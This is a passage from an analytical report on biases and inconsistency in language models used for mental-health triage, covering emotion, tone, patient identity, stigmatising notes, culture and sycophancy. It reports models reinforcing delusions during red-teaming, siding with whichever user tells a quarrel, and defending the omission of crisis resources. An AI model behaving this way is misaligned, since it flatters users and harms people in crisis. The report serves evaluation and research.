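TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes a broader study by Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues. They used prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, and then tried to reduce these states with mindfulness exercises such as breathing. The exercises lowered the scores. After prompts that induced sadness, the models also completed unfinished sentences more negatively, a bias also found in research on depression in people.

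Some of these results are weaker than they sound. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise, and that the researchers measured the negative bias in only one model. They also repeated each condition only five times. More fundamentally, Aceituno Cea questions whether a model that gives anxious answers is in an altered state or just playing a part well. If a prompt opens with a first-person account of an ambush and then asks how tense "I" am, "very" is the natural continuation no matter who is writing.

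None of these researchers think that the models feel anything. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the anxiety a metaphor, and TU Dresden describes the responses as patterns learned from training data. A questionnaire score is therefore not a good reason to worry about the model's feelings, but its judgements could still be inconsistent. If a distressing paragraph about somebody else changes Alex's code, the crisis team arrives sooner or later than it should. A model that rated itself as terrified would still be usable if it gave each call the same code it would have given otherwise. The effect on decisions is what matters, and Ben-Zion and colleagues left medical decisions to future work.

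Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested decisions, though in a card game. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. A good player gradually moves to the second pair. The researchers had four small, openly available models imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then play the game under three software designs.

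On average, the emotions did not significantly change how well the models played, whereas earlier research had found that mood affects people's early choices in this game. Each condition had only 18 runs, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Anger did affect some combinations of model and software. When GPT-OSS-20B had mostly drawn from the bad decks in its first 20 turns, an angry scene made it less likely to switch in the next 20. Under the simplest design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 turns earlier, but it made GPT-OSS-20B settle later. The researchers compared many combinations, so chance could account for some of these results, although the Qwen2.5-7B result was strong (p = 0.0003). A triage model that stuck to its first assessment of a caller in the same way would be dangerous on a long call, but small models playing a card game are weak evidence for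 or against that happening.

### Tone in medical triage

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians and models judged the same medical cases written in different tones. The researchers used GPT-4o to make patients' descriptions more emotional and colloquial, or more anxious and hesitant, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. The physicians and models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Ten physicians took part, and none saw two versions of the same case, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with Saim and Jiang's four raters. The researchers took the majority answer from three runs of each model.

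On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answers 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average physician (90.5%). The emotional wording lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original cases but never lost more than four points. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and changes in wording often made this worse.

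These falls may overstate the effect of tone, because the researchers rewrote the tone of only two of their four sets of cases, and those two may have been harder. In a stricter analysis, they compared each rewritten case with its own original and kept only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the two changes of tone and two changes to the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way almost guarantees that the physicians will look consistent. But the analysis also shows that the models often changed their advice when the physicians' majority recommendation did not change, which matters more for a service.

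All five models were fairly old or small, and the cases came from general medicine. In psychiatry, tone may itself be evidence of risk, so a triage model shouldn't ignore it completely.

### When relatives play down the symptoms

Callers often pass on someone else's opinion of how serious things are. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how such opinions affect ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles such as lack of insurance, and in whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency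 department.

Half of the vignettes had one right answer. The other half were borderline, which meant that three physicians considered two neighbouring levels reasonable. In the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a reassuring relative (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a smaller ratio:

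(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The reported figure is probably higher because the analysis compared each vignette with itself. The effect is clear either way, but it was not significant in the clear-cut cases. This fits the idea that a small influence changes an answer only when the decision is already close.

Only 21 of the 40 shifts in ChatGPT Health's answers were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts with a reassuring relative stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In these cases the relatives' remarks seem to have added noise more than bias. The noise would still matter on a real call, since the same patient could get a different answer depending on whether a relative had said it was probably nothing.

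ChatGPT Health made worse mistakes for other reasons. It recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, whereas the 15 chatbots leaned towards urgency in psychiatric cases. But those 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses involved an asthma attack. ChatGPT Health missed none of a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

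### Crisis messages that come and go

ChatGPT Health could also display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results to the vignette. Normal blood test results don't predict whether someone will take an overdose. The recommended timeframe stayed at 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

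The researchers then tested more vignettes of patients with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes, and the other ten never triggered it in 160 responses. Only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind triggered it. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method, which is roughly the reverse of what a clinician would want.

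A test of repeatability would have missed this problem. Within each version of the pill case, the banner appeared either 16 times out of 16 or not at all, even as the patient's race and sex changed. It was inconsistent only between versions that called for the same response. These results come from one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

### Longer conversations

Most of these experiments used a single message, whereas people in distress usually exchange several. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and a list of things a good reply should do, such as recognising the danger, calming the person down or naming a suitable crisis service. A panel of three models, including at least one of the 25 tested,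 decided which items each reply covered, and its decisions agreed well with clinicians' own. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available credit, and the median model earned 71.4%.

The models were better at recognising distress than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Of the 200 incomplete conversations the researchers examined, 94.5% contained some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. By those figures, models offered no route to help in only about 2% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). The usual fault was advice that was too general or left out a step. The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) made the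 problem sound worse than it was by reporting that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

In a follow-up test, models usually chose their own reply over one that included the missing item, though they nearly always identified the reply that included it when told what to look for. Some produced arguments that leaving out a crisis resource had been right. The omissions look more like a different standard of care than an inability to meet the clinicians' standard, which is itself open to question. But a service that uses such a model also adopts the model's standard.

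One model's safety filter reacted more to tone than to danger. It returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Scores were lower in conversations with several messages than in single exchanges (68.5% compared with 74.2%). Models may get worse as a conversation goes on, or the longer conversations may just have been harder. Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages. The scoring also counted only the final reply, and in 21% of the incomplete longer conversations that the researchers examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier and not repeated it. Rein and colleagues tried to measure any decline message by message, but stopped because clinicians' ratings of individual replies agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of about 0.03).

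In 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave, and they succeeded in 18. The most common failure was sycophancy, a tendency to side with or please the user, and in ten of the conversations the model reinforced psychotic beliefs. These results are worrying, but they come from one small model and from testers who were trying to make it fail, and the labels don't show when each conversation went wrong.

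Newer models seem to respond better to users in crisis. In August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with such users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also put users in touch with human support more often. They still struggled when the danger was less obvious, for instance when a user asked for help with a story that might be about their own suicide.

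Researchers know much less about ordinary distress. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, although people also talk to chatbots about everyday stress and difficult relationships. A separated parent who is furious about the flat is in no danger, so a test built around crisis lines would show little about how that anger affects a model's advice.

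## How a patient's identity, history and culture change the judgement

A model's triage decision can depend on who the patient is and on how earlier clinicians described them. In recent tests, a psychiatric history or a dismissive phrase in the notes often lowered a patient's priority or led to less treatment. The effects of race and gender varied more between models and tasks, and most of the tests provide little evidence about the effect of culture.

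### How a group detail enters a judgement

Models learn from human writing, which mentions some illnesses more often alongside some groups of people. Mentioning the group then makes the illness more likely to appear in the model's answer, and vice versa. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made up a Black patient 97% of the time. Black Americans do get sarcoidosis more often than white Americans, but the difference is far too small to explain that figure.

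A model's triage judgement can be biased even when the prompt doesn't name the patient's group. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 details that can stand in for a patient's background, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and found discriminatory shifts in emergency triage. A medication or the phrasing of a complaint can hint at a group even after race and gender are deleted from the record.

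The record can also reflect an earlier clinician's attitude. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* reports that terms such as "drug addict" and "non-compliant" get copied from one note to the next, so many later readers see them. In an invented example, one note says that Alex threatens overdoses for attention, while another says that she has told staff about a planned overdose three times this year and accepted help each time. Both notes could describe the same three events, but a model that reads only the first might well choose a less urgent triage code.

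Third, a detail about the patient's group may change the diagnosis, which then changes the urgency. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint 30 times for each kind of patient, changing only the stated age and gender. The complaint was a two-week headache that painkillers didn't help, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency department.

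| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone. But they tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to send them to an ordinary doctor's appointment. For men, they more often raised the possibility of a tumour. The likelier diagnosis does differ for young women, but Wong objects that both conditions need urgent investigation, because untreated pressure can permanently damage sight.

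The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because Claude gave 87% of the 38-year-old women the same diagnosis and still sent all of them to an emergency department. Wong also tested only one set of symptoms, used cheaper models rather than the strongest ones, and did not ask clinicians what they would have done. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen in psychiatry, where a model that sees "borderline personality disorder" in Alex's record might treat her overdose threat as typical of the diagnosis, and so as less urgent than the same threat from someone without a diagnosis.

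### When a detail should matter

Wong's experiment was a counterfactual test. Lee and colleagues write the requirement for passing such a test as an equation. If x is the clinical information and d₁ and d₂ are two descriptions of the patient's sex and race, a model f passes when

f(x, d₁) = f(x, d₂)

If the answers differ by more than they would if the same input were repeated, the changed detail must have caused the difference. The test does not show why the model responded to that detail.

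The equation also assumes that the answer ought to stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sex in particular may sometimes justify a different triage level, but they make the assumption because the Emergency Severity Index has no explicit rules based on sex or race. A better criterion is whether a detail about the patient changes the chance of danger, or what would help, once everything else about the case is known. By that standard, the same detail can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. An earlier overdose is strong evidence on a crisis line but has little to do with a swollen leg. Gender was relevant to the diagnosis of Wong's patients but probably not to how soon they needed a scan.

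Testing for bias is harder with psychiatric history than with race, because good mental health triage has to take that history into account. But a model that gives it too much weight might discount the patient's other symptoms.

### Psychiatric history and stigmatising language

One way round this problem is to check the model's choice against what later happened to the patient. Philip Jarrett, an emergency physician at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, and colleagues did this in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method. The researchers took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source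 models which patient in each pair should come first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added a single detail, drawn from 18 kinds, and ran 221,556 comparisons. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, adding a psychiatric history moved the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor did so in up to 9.4%, and this detail was harmful in every model and at both hospitals. These are the worst figures for any combination of model and hospital, so the usual effect was smaller. But emergency departments see many people with psychiatric histories, so even one wrong switch in every 20 or 30 comparisons would affect a lot of patients.

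Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

A psychiatric history might in principle make physical deterioration less likely, in which case a model would be right to give it some weight. The study can't rule this out, because the researchers added the details themselves. When they compared neutral and stigmatising versions of the same idea, the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This gap may not be due to tone alone, because the published examples also differ in their facts. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes someone in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone who injected heroin that day. A model should probably respond to that difference, but not by making the second patient wait longer.

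In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the facts closer to constant. Specialists in medical stigma wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then reworded up to 21 phrases in each note. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Some new phrases cast doubt on the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Others blamed the patient for missing treatment or used a demeaning stereotype. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive.

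All nine models leaned towards less treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single phrase produced a significant shift, and more phrases produced a larger one. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. The researchers also tested every version of the notes with 128 combinations of name, age, gender, race and similar details, which mattered far less than the wording. The temperature was zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the results.

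Fibromyalgia was the most affected of the four conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no laboratory test confirms it, so a model has little other evidence to weigh against a doubting phrase. Most psychiatric conditions also lack a confirming laboratory test, so psychiatric notes seem especially vulnerable to such phrases, but the researchers did not test any.

Two things make the result a little less alarming. The scoring counts more care as better, but the 15 chatbots described earlier already erred heavily on the side of urgency, so for some patients less treatment may have been closer to what a good doctor would choose. And a few of the rewordings still changed the facts, as when "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone". But neither objection would explain why rewording a single phrase affected so many different models.

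Physicians react to such phrases too. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors who read stigmatising notes managed patients less aggressively, and Jarrett's team points out that human staff give lower priority to patients they see as "frequent flyers". The effect on models is therefore weak evidence that they are worse than people. It is a stronger objection to the idea that a model can correct human bias, since the bias reaches the model through notes that humans write. A nurse who knows that a colleague tends to be harsh about certain patients can also allow for it, but a model usually can't when it reads an unsigned phrase from four years ago.

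The wording of notes may depend on the patient's group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York that linked negative language in emergency psychiatric notes to disparities in who was later diagnosed with schizophrenia. If clinicians express more doubt in notes about some groups than others, a model that ignores race could still treat those groups worse. A counterfactual test that changed only the patient's race would miss this, because it would leave the doubting phrases unchanged.

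### Sexuality and race

Jarrett and colleagues' finding on race seems to contradict an earlier and larger study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025). Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, and they recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The pattern held in all nine models.

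A ratio of six or seven could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%, which would affect a psychiatric team very differently. Either way, the clinical facts had not changed. The higher rates of depression among gay and transgender people do not justify sending someone with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment, and some patients would reasonably be insulted by the suggestion.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that lowered the priority of a patient who would deteriorate. Omar and colleagues found that labels such as "Black" and "homeless" tended to raise a patient's priority or lead to more intervention. A label that makes a model treat a patient as more urgent would count as a bias in Omar's kind of test but not as a harm in Jarrett's. Needless procedures and assessments can also harm people, but comparing who should be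 seen first doesn't reveal that harm.

Race has also affected the psychiatric treatment that AI models propose. Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical model ten cases covering five diagnoses. Each case left the patient's race out, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that the models were more likely to propose inferior treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. The diagnoses were less affected, and most scored 1.5 or below.

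Ten cases and two raters are limited evidence for a general conclusion, and the ratings of "inferior treatment" were partly subjective. But if the pattern is real, a service that checked only whether its model gave Black and white patients the same diagnosis would wrongly conclude that it treated them alike.

A newer study, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026), found large differences in diagnosis. The researchers wrote 1,152 vignettes and gave them to ten models or model versions. Half of the vignettes clearly described anorexia nervosa. In the other half, the researchers made the signs vaguer and added details, such as low motivation and social withdrawal, that could point to another illness. Each vignette began with a short description of the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence.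 The clinical text that followed was identical within each matched pair.

The clear cases produced an anorexia diagnosis almost every time, whoever the patient was. The vague cases did so only 24% of the time on average, and their diagnoses depended heavily on how the patient was described. The odds of a major depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients with the same symptoms, and 9.6 times as high for Latino and Latina patients. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for white patients.

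McCalla and colleagues describe the first figure, an odds ratio of 6.1, as "over 6 times more likely", which overstates the effect unless the diagnosis is rare. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model diagnosed depression in 10% of white patients, this ratio would mean it did so in about 40% of Black patients, or four times the rate. If it diagnosed depression in 50% of white patients, the figure for Black patients would be about 86%, which is still a large difference but less than twice the rate.

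Some of these shifts resemble the habits of clinicians, who tend to miss anorexia in patients who don't fit the image of a thin, white, well-off girl. But the models were less likely to diagnose anorexia in female patients than in male ones, which is the opposite of the clinicians' pattern. So knowing the bias of clinicians isn't enough to predict a model's bias. A changed diagnosis could also affect urgency, much as in Wong's example. A clinician who reads "depression" may not think to check whether a patient who has lost weight is in physical danger from starvation.

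The difference between the clear and vague vignettes may explain why Bouguettaya and colleagues found less bias in diagnosis than McCalla and colleagues did. If most of the ten cases had an obvious diagnosis, the patient's race was unlikely to change it. Similarly, a relative's reassurance changed ChatGPT Health's recommendation mainly in borderline cases. In that study, the patient's race and sex made no significant difference, although the researchers could not rule out a clinically important one.

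### Gender in emergency triage

Young and Matthews tested five models for gender bias in triage. They took the records of more than 9,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, added invented first names, and made a second version of each record with the patient's gender and name switched. The models assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano, the most consistent of the five models, and in 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs but only about 0.4% of simple repeats, so random variation explains very little of the change in at least that model.

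The direction of the gender difference varied by model. When DeepSeek V3.1 gave the two versions different urgency levels, the woman got the less urgent one about twice as often as the man. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio was 1.34 to 1. Nemotron very slightly favoured women.

How often a model's judgement changes with the patient's gender and which gender loses out are separate problems. Out of 1,000 pairs, Gemini would change its judgement in about 117, with about 67 going against the woman and 50 against the man, so women would lose out in 17 more pairs than men. Nemotron would change its judgement in about 438, with around 210 going against the woman and 228 against the man, so men would lose out in 18 more pairs than women. Most of Nemotron's problem therefore looks like noise that a change of gender happens to trigger, and an average over all patients would hide it. For an individual patient,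 a name and a pronoun could change the wait in more than two cases out of five.

Gemini's net difference is close to an estimate from France. Young and Matthews cite a study of more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital, in which a model gave a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient appeared as female. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a small study, but it can affect many patients in a busy hospital.

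Lee and colleagues looked at sex and race together. They made 12 versions of each of about 190 real cases and gave them to seven models, all now old. The difference between male and female versions was larger in some racial groups than in others. A hospital that checked sex and race separately could therefore find two small average effects and overlook a larger one for, say, Asian women.

### Why the studies disagree

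Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. The two genders fared differently under DeepSeek and Nemotron on identical records, and Jarrett has said that bias varies so much by model that hospitals should test each tool against real outcomes before using it. A single model can also be fair on one mental health task and much less fair on a similar one, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) added identity details to two mental health tasks and scored eight models for fairness from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on detecting suicide risk and 0.10 on a more general classification of risk, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.63 and 0.53.

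The form of the question can also affect how much bias a study finds. If a model must choose between two closely matched patients, a small change in its assessment of one can reverse their order. The same change will often have no visible effect if the model assigns each patient a triage level separately. Bias can show up in many more ways when a study asks for a treatment plan, since the plan may differ in its drugs, tests, referrals or follow-up.

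Studies also differ in how they indicate a patient's group. Most state it outright, and companies may have trained their models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Lee and colleagues cite research that found hidden biases against speakers of African American English when the text indicated race through dialect. Huang and colleagues found that a phrase expressing doubt had a much larger effect than a demographic label. A model can therefore look fair when a prompt says "a Black patient" and still respond badly to the way some Black patients speak or to what doctors have written about them.

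The choice of what to compare a model's answers with probably matters most. Omar, McCalla and their colleagues compared a model's answers with its own answers about other groups. This can show that a label changed the judgement, but not which answer was better. A model can also be compared with the triage nurse's original code, but Lee and colleagues warn that such codes are first assessments made with little information, and that nurses make mistakes. If the nurses who assigned the codes underestimated women's pain, a model that did the same would score well.

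An outcome is usually a better reference, but some outcomes depend heavily on doctors' opinions. Young and Matthews checked the models' urgency levels against who was later admitted to hospital. By this measure, DeepSeek treated men and women almost equally, even though it more often gave the woman the less urgent level when they switched a patient's gender. Suppose doctors admit 30% of men with a certain complaint and 20% of women. A model that rates the women as less urgent will predict admissions accurately for both. That may be reasonable if the women were less ill. But if doctors were too quick to send them home, the model has learned the doctors' bias, and the admission figures make it look fair. Jarrett and colleagues used deterioration, which depends less on a doctor's opinion.

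Young and Matthews distinguish three kinds of fairness. A model can rate men and women as urgent equally often, give a patient the same urgency level whichever gender the record states, or predict later admissions equally accurately for both groups. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that, except in special cases, some common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once when the outcome is more frequent in one group than the other. So a claim that a triage model is unbiased means little unless it specifies which kind of fairness was checked.

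### What models assume about whole populations

To take account of a person's background, a model needs accurate ideas about how people with different backgrounds fare. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested this by asking GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7 to fill in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, as if they were patients. Keough described 120 kinds of American by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, each in two styles, and ran every description 30 times per model, for a total of 28,800 responses. PHQ-8 scores range from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more usually counts as a sign of depression that may need treatment.

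The simulated patients were believable individually, but as a population they differed greatly from real adults. Of those with high scores, 97% also met a basic rule for diagnosing depression, that a person must have either low mood or a loss of interest. But every group that Keough could compare with a large national health survey scored between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high. Among the simulated patients, 18.2% reached 10 points, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of these 14,400 responses reached the severe range, which includes about one in 170 real adults. The figures leave out the transgender profiles, because no national survey provides a benchmark for them.

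The models also removed some differences between groups and exaggerated another. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults on average, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. Both gaps disappeared in the simulation. The gap between people with low and high incomes is about two points in the survey but was almost five in the simulation. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct these errors.

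Some of the overall inflation comes from the survey data used for comparison. The main data ended in 2018, and depression has become more common since. Using figures from 2021 to 2023 reduces the excess by about one point. People who fill in such a form at a clinic also tend to score higher than people in a household survey, and Keough estimates that roughly half of the excess would remain if the comparison were with ordinary primary care patients. The study also used cheap models and gave them only a demographic profile, whereas a triage model would have the caller's symptoms. It is best read as a measure of how these models score people from demographics alone. Demographics may influence the answer more when a case is vague, as in McCalla and colleagues' blurred descriptions of anorexia.

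### One norm for everyone, or one that fits the person

American racial and income groups are not the same as cultures, and none of these experiments shows how a model handles the same distress expressed in different cultural terms. McCalla and colleagues wrote that some patients "speak limited English", and Jarrett and colleagues added language to some records, but in both cases the accounts were still written in fluent English. A real caller with limited English might describe the problem in a few plain words, leave out something important, or translate an expression that makes little sense in English, and neither study tested accounts like that.

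Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Lv and colleagues' emotional tasks in Chinese than in English. The model that labelled Hausa stories agreed with itself far more than with the human annotators, so a model can be consistent in a language and still interpret it differently from the people who speak it.

A model can give everyone the same answer and still judge some people less accurately than others. If it applied one country's idea of normal grief to everyone, it would pass any counterfactual test that changed only the patient's ethnicity, but it would still misjudge people who grieve differently. The American psychiatrists who diagnosed the young man from Brooklyn with schizophrenia also applied a single norm, which seemed reasonable to them because they had all learned it.

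Suppose many bereaved people in one community hear the voice of a dead relative, but few in another do. In this invented example, 4 in 100 callers from the first community who mention a voice are in immediate danger, compared with 30 in 100 from the second. A service sends a team whenever the chance of danger is above 9%, the threshold that follows from treating a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless visit.

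A model that applied one norm to everyone would estimate a 17% risk of danger in each case, since 34 of the 200 cases are dangerous, and would send a team to all of them. That makes 166 needless visits, many to people who are grieving in a way their neighbours would find ordinary. A model with a separate norm for each community would send a team only to the second community, making 70 needless visits but missing four emergencies. If each missed emergency counts as ten needless visits, its total is 110, compared with 166 for the single norm. The separate norms do better on average, but all four missed people would be from the first community, and the model would miss them because they belong to it.

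The separate norms also work only if the model has the right rates, and Keough's results suggest it may not. A model that doubled the income gap and failed to reproduce the racial gaps would be a poor source of assumptions about grief in a small community that appears far less often in its training text.

In the Victorian training case about Riley, an elder rings about him because he hears his dead grandmother. A good clinician would ask about the voice. Riley's background may well explain it, and the elder is better placed than most triage clinicians to say whether it is unusual. But his grandmother is calling him to join her, and he has stopped looking after himself. Those facts suggest danger whatever his culture, and a model that attributed the whole call to cultural difference would miss them.

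## Judging a dispute from one side's account

When one person describes a quarrel and asks who was right, language models often side with that person. If each person describes the same quarrel in a separate conversation, many models tell both that they did nothing wrong. Models seem more consistent in legal cases, where neither party is asking, but that consistency also has drawbacks.

### One quarrel, two accounts

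In an invented example, Tom lends his brother £2,000 from the savings he shares with his partner, Nina, without telling her. Nina finds out and confronts him in front of his parents. That night, each asks the same chatbot who was in the wrong. Nina writes that her partner gave away their savings behind her back and called her cruel for bringing it up. Tom writes that his brother was about to lose his flat, and that his partner humiliated him for helping. Neither lies, but Nina leaves out the brother's flat and the parents, and Tom leaves out that half the money was hers.

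A friend who knew both Nina and Tom could fill in what each of them leaves out, but the chatbot has only the account it is given. If it tells Nina that she had every right to be angry and tells Tom that he did what any brother would do, each gets an outside opinion in their favour without knowing that the chatbot would have backed the other just as readily.

An account like this is weak evidence of who was at fault. Suppose half of the people who ask such questions were mainly to blame for the quarrel. Those who weren't to blame give an account that makes them look innocent 90% of the time, and those who were manage it 70% of the time. The chance that someone with an innocent-sounding account really was innocent is then

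0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

A model that took every such account at face value would be wrong 44% of the time.

### Why models side with the user

Sycophancy probably comes largely from training. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies. This training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Someone who has just described a quarrel will often prefer the reply that takes their side.

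Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a validating reply over a critical one 55% of the time. A standard formula turns this into a difference in reward of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards higher rewards, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a validating reply by

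e^(0.2 / β)

If β is 0.1, the odds that a model validates people are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that used to validate people half the time would do so 88% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but real training data contain a slight preference of this kind. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, drawn from the kind of datasets developers use for this training. It found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, so these preferences may not explain every form of sycophancy.

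### Giving a model both sides

Many tests of sycophancy check whether a model gives up a correct fact when the user disagrees. A quarrel has no such fact, so researchers often compare models' judgements with a crowd's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Voters had blamed the poster in all of them, but 11 models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. That could be sycophancy, or the models might just have more lenient standards than the Reddit voters.

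The ELEPHANT benchmark tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story by giving it each person's account separately. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the voters had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model with lenient or unusual standards should still favour one side, so they counted how often each model told both people that they were not at fault. The 11 models, tested between March and September 2025, did this in 48% of pairs on average.

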